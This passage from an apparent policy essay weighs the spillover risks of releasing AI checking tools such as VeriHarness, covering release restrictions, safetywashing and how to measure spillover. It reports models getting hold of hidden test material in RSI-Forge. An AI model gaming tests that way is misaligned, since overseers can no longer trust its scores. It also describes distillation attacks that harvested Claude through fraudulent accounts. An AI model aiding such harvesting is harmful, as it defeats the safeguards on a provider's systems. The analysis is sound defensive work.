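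In one example with three attempts, the task is to report a company's revenue. Two attempts take 100 million from a draft report, one takes 120 million from the final report, and all three give the amount in dollars. The resolver finds that the final report replaced the draft. The challenger finds that the currency should be euros. The corrected answer, 120 million euros, is not in any of the attempts.

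Checking answers matters even when a model's attempts agree, because agreement is a poor guide to whether an answer is right. On one set of professional tasks, when all ten of Claude Opus 4.8's attempts agreed on a value, that value was wrong 34% of the time. When the attempts disagreed, at least one was right 74% of the time, but the most common answer was right only 47% of the time.

Across five sets of tasks, using VeriHarness to pick an attempt raised the average score by 4.4 points with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 4.1 with Claude Opus 4.8. Adding corrections increased the gains to 6.2 and 6.4 points. The corrected version is new work, so a single editing pass per task makes VeriHarness a generation-side tool.

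The spillover from publishing VeriHarness is smaller than these gains suggest. With either model, an ordinary agent with the same files and tools gained 3.5 points when asked to check and revise the attempts without the VeriHarness procedure. The procedure therefore adds about 3 points to what a developer could do without it.

VeriHarness can also improve while the model stays the same. It keeps a library of things to check, such as whether a growth rate covers the years in its label. Zhang and colleagues started with an empty library and let the model add checks based on its failures on practice tasks. This raised scores on new tasks by 11.0 points in one set and 5.7 in another.

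VeriHarness's builders did not use it to train a model, but they call turning its records into training data "a natural next step". Each record links a claim to the check, the evidence and the verdict. The tool doesn't yet give each attempt an overall score that could serve as a reward, which the builders leave to future work. They also released about 26,000 attempts, which cost more than $100,000 to produce.

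Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 come from different companies and are not successive versions of one model, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gain grows or shrinks as models improve. A builder deciding whether to publish such a tool should consider the models people will be able to use with it next year. Running the tool as a service would at least let the builder delay upgrading the underlying model.

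### What release restrictions can do

A builder can publish a tool's findings and keep the tool private. Others then cannot request verdicts on new work, which most training methods need. But safety researchers also cannot use the tool to check their own drafts, and they may be unable to check the published findings. The anonymous audit of Saez and Zucman was hard to check because the auditor released neither code nor data. Detailed findings are easier to check, as when SAI Labs reported discrepancies that readers could confirm for themselves.

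Even published findings can become training data if there are enough of them. The idea generator from Scientist World was trained by reinforcement learning on only 1,500 measured results, and the Hugging Face challenge produced public records on 2,226 papers. Findings about a few dozen safety papers carry much less risk.

Another choice is hosted access, in which the builder runs the checker and users submit work to it. The builder can then limit the number of verdicts and watch for suspicious patterns. If a training run needs a million verdicts and each account can request 100 a day, one account would need 27 years, but 20,000 accounts would need half a day.

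Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a network of that size, which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic found that three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had obtained more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek was responsible for over 150,000 of those exchanges, including tasks in which Claude graded answers against rubrics and so served as a reward model for reinforcement learning. Claude is a general-purpose model, not a safety checker, but the builder of a hosted checker would want to prevent the same kind of reuse.

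Anthropic has since made harvesting harder, and estimates in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that new methods cut the data taken by around 90% to 99%. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, the company banned tens of thousands of accounts, and its filter blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests.

These methods would probably protect a checker less well. They mainly guard Claude's reasoning, which Anthropic can withhold while still giving customers an answer. A checker's verdict is the answer, so its builder can't withhold it from users. Even if the best figure, a 99% cut, applied to 150,000 verdicts, 1,500 would remain, as many as Scientist World's idea generator used.

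Protection also costs money and inconveniences honest users. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that Anthropic now charges for some blocked requests, including legitimate ones blocked by mistake, and that several developers had to change their software. Anthropic doesn't know how long the defences will work. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that the company has also turned away significant revenue. A small safety group could hardly afford these costs, and its users might not want to send unpublished work to somebody else's server.

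A builder can instead publish the checking software but keep the test items secret. For a tool that looks for planted flaws, the test items are the flawed papers and the list of flaws. Secrecy stops developers from training on the exact items, though they can write similar ones. It also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in the test, which can be serious mistakes. The CORE-Bench team found that its grader had rejected eight correct answers.

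Evidence on whether secrecy works is sparse. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a safety test that its makers update, found that models did worse on average with modernised prompts than with the old ones. Developers may have tuned their models to the old prompts, or the new ones may be harder. Scale AI's RSI-Forge provides more direct evidence of secrecy failing, since models sometimes got hold of hidden test material there.

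Licences that forbid training would not hinder most safety users, but they would rule out using the checker to train a model to cheat less. They mainly deter companies that fear a lawsuit or bad publicity. The three Chinese laboratories broke Anthropic's terms of service, and Anthropic could trace them only because their requests passed through its systems. It compared network addresses and other details of the requests, and linked some accounts to particular researchers. The builder of a downloadable checker would not have these request records.

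Informal rules have a poor record too. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from research on whether image models can handle blurred or damaged pictures. Early researchers proposed scores that accounted for a model's general ability, but later work increasingly used scores that rose with it.

Sharing a checker only with selected groups stops outsiders from using it, provided that nobody in those groups passes it on. Coordinal Research chose this approach for its research scaffold. But this restriction shuts out newcomers and independent safety researchers, who may have the fewest alternatives. Vetting is also hard. Anthropic had to tighten its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because impostors exploited these routes most often. A scheme that gives safety researchers special access would be an obvious target too.

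Large AI companies could use selective access to favour safety research. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI* forecasts that AI will speed up most areas of capabilities research tenfold before it does the same for safety research. It proposes that companies give safety researchers privileged access to their tools. This would make s larger than c while the head start lasted, but a company would have to withhold a useful tool from its own capabilities staff.

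### Rebuilding a checker

A well-funded laboratory can get around all these restrictions by building its own version, which may take little human work. For example, language models wrote Meta's rubrics, and experts approved 84% of the items in the machine-learning set. About eight months after Goel and colleagues published the data, Wang and colleagues used one of the test sets in PaperGym and released 20,000 training tasks of their own.

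Restrictions therefore work best against small developers and only delay large ones. Safety researchers who can't afford to build their own version may have to wait much longer. Keeping an ordinary reviewer or pipeline secret could easily hinder safety work more than it hinders the leading capabilities teams.

Keeping part of a checker secret is more worthwhile when it depends on information that others can't easily produce. For example, a group might spend years replicating safety experiments by hand and recording which ones failed. Another company could copy the group's software in weeks, but it would have to repeat the experiments to get the same results. The group could publish the software and keep some of the results private for testing.

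### Measuring spillover before release

A builder can estimate r by training a copy of a model on the tool's verdicts, as another developer might. The builder gives a second copy the same amount of training on verdicts from a general-purpose model with good instructions, then tests both copies on safety tasks and general research tasks that neither checker has graded. The difference between their scores is what the tool adds to methods that developers already have.

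Suppose the general-purpose grader raises a model's safety score by 4 points and its research score by 6, while the tool raises them by 10 and 7. The tool's own contribution is 6 points on safety and 1 on research. This looks excellent, but more capable models may score higher on the safety test anyway. The builder can subtract the gain that better research ability would predict:

excess safety gain = safety gain − b × research gain.

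Here b is how many points the safety score usually rises, across existing models, for each extra point on research. If b is 0.8, the excess is 6 − 0.8 × 1 = 5.2 points. If the tool had added 7 points on research, the excess would be only 0.4, and nearly all the safety gain would be what any comparable improvement in capability brings.

This correction builds on an idea from Ren and colleagues, who asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides general capability. They combined dozens of models' results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model, which captured about 70% of the variation in those results. They then compared how the models ranked on this score with how they ranked on each safety benchmark.

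About half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability. Benchmarks for scalable oversight (supervising AI on work that people struggle to evaluate) were among the most closely correlated with it. Two common ones, GPQA and QuALITY, had correlations of 77.7% and 88.8%. Ren and colleagues warn that this overlap allows "safetywashing", where developers present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety.

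The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of topic. One measure of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another had a 20.1% correlation. Ren and colleagues concluded that intuitive arguments are a poor way to predict which benchmarks track capability, which is also a reason to distrust the scores in the table of five tools until someone tests them.

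Ren and colleagues compared finished models and did not train any, so a high correlation shows only that capable models tend to do well on a benchmark. To find out whether training on the benchmark makes a model more capable, a builder still needs to run the training experiment.

More recent studies make choosing safety tasks look harder. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models on four safety benchmarks for AI agents. One of these, R-Judge, is close to a checking task because the model reads records of what agents did and decides which are unsafe. Models' accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe records, correlated at 0.71 with their scores on a test of general knowledge. The share of safe records that they correctly passed correlated at only 0.16 with the same test. A builder who measured only overall accuracy could mistake general knowledge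 for better safety judgement.

R-Judge's usual score, F1, has a worse fault. About 53% of the records are unsafe, so a model that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models that gave usable answers. Small samples can also mislead. Among the first seven models, those better at passing safe records tended to be worse at avoiding harmful tasks (correlation −0.64), but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02.

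On other benchmarks, the link between capability and safety varies. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that operate computers, more capable models generally behaved more safely. In *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models use dangerous abilities, capability had little to do with the result. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) finds that benchmarks can rank the same models in contradictory orders. A spillover test should therefore use several safety tasks and report each result separately, because an average could hide a loss on the task that matters most.

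No published study seems to have run such a test on a checker built for safety research. The test would cost far less on a small model than on a leading one, but the small model might learn different things from the same verdicts. The builder should run the test before release, because a bad result is of little use once people have downloaded the tool.

Training experiments measure only r. Estimating s and c requires measuring how much the tool helps people who use it directly. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that AI companies track how fast they are automating safety research compared with capabilities research. The easiest methods are tests of AI on research tasks and surveys that ask staff how much faster they work. Randomised trials take much more effort. To test a checker this way, a company could give it to randomly chosen safety and capabilities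 teams and compare how long projects take with and without it.

Surveys would be cheaper, but people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them. Companies may also refuse to publish results that reveal how fast their research is moving. Chan and colleagues suggest sharing sensitive figures only with outside auditors or key government officials, who could compare s and c.
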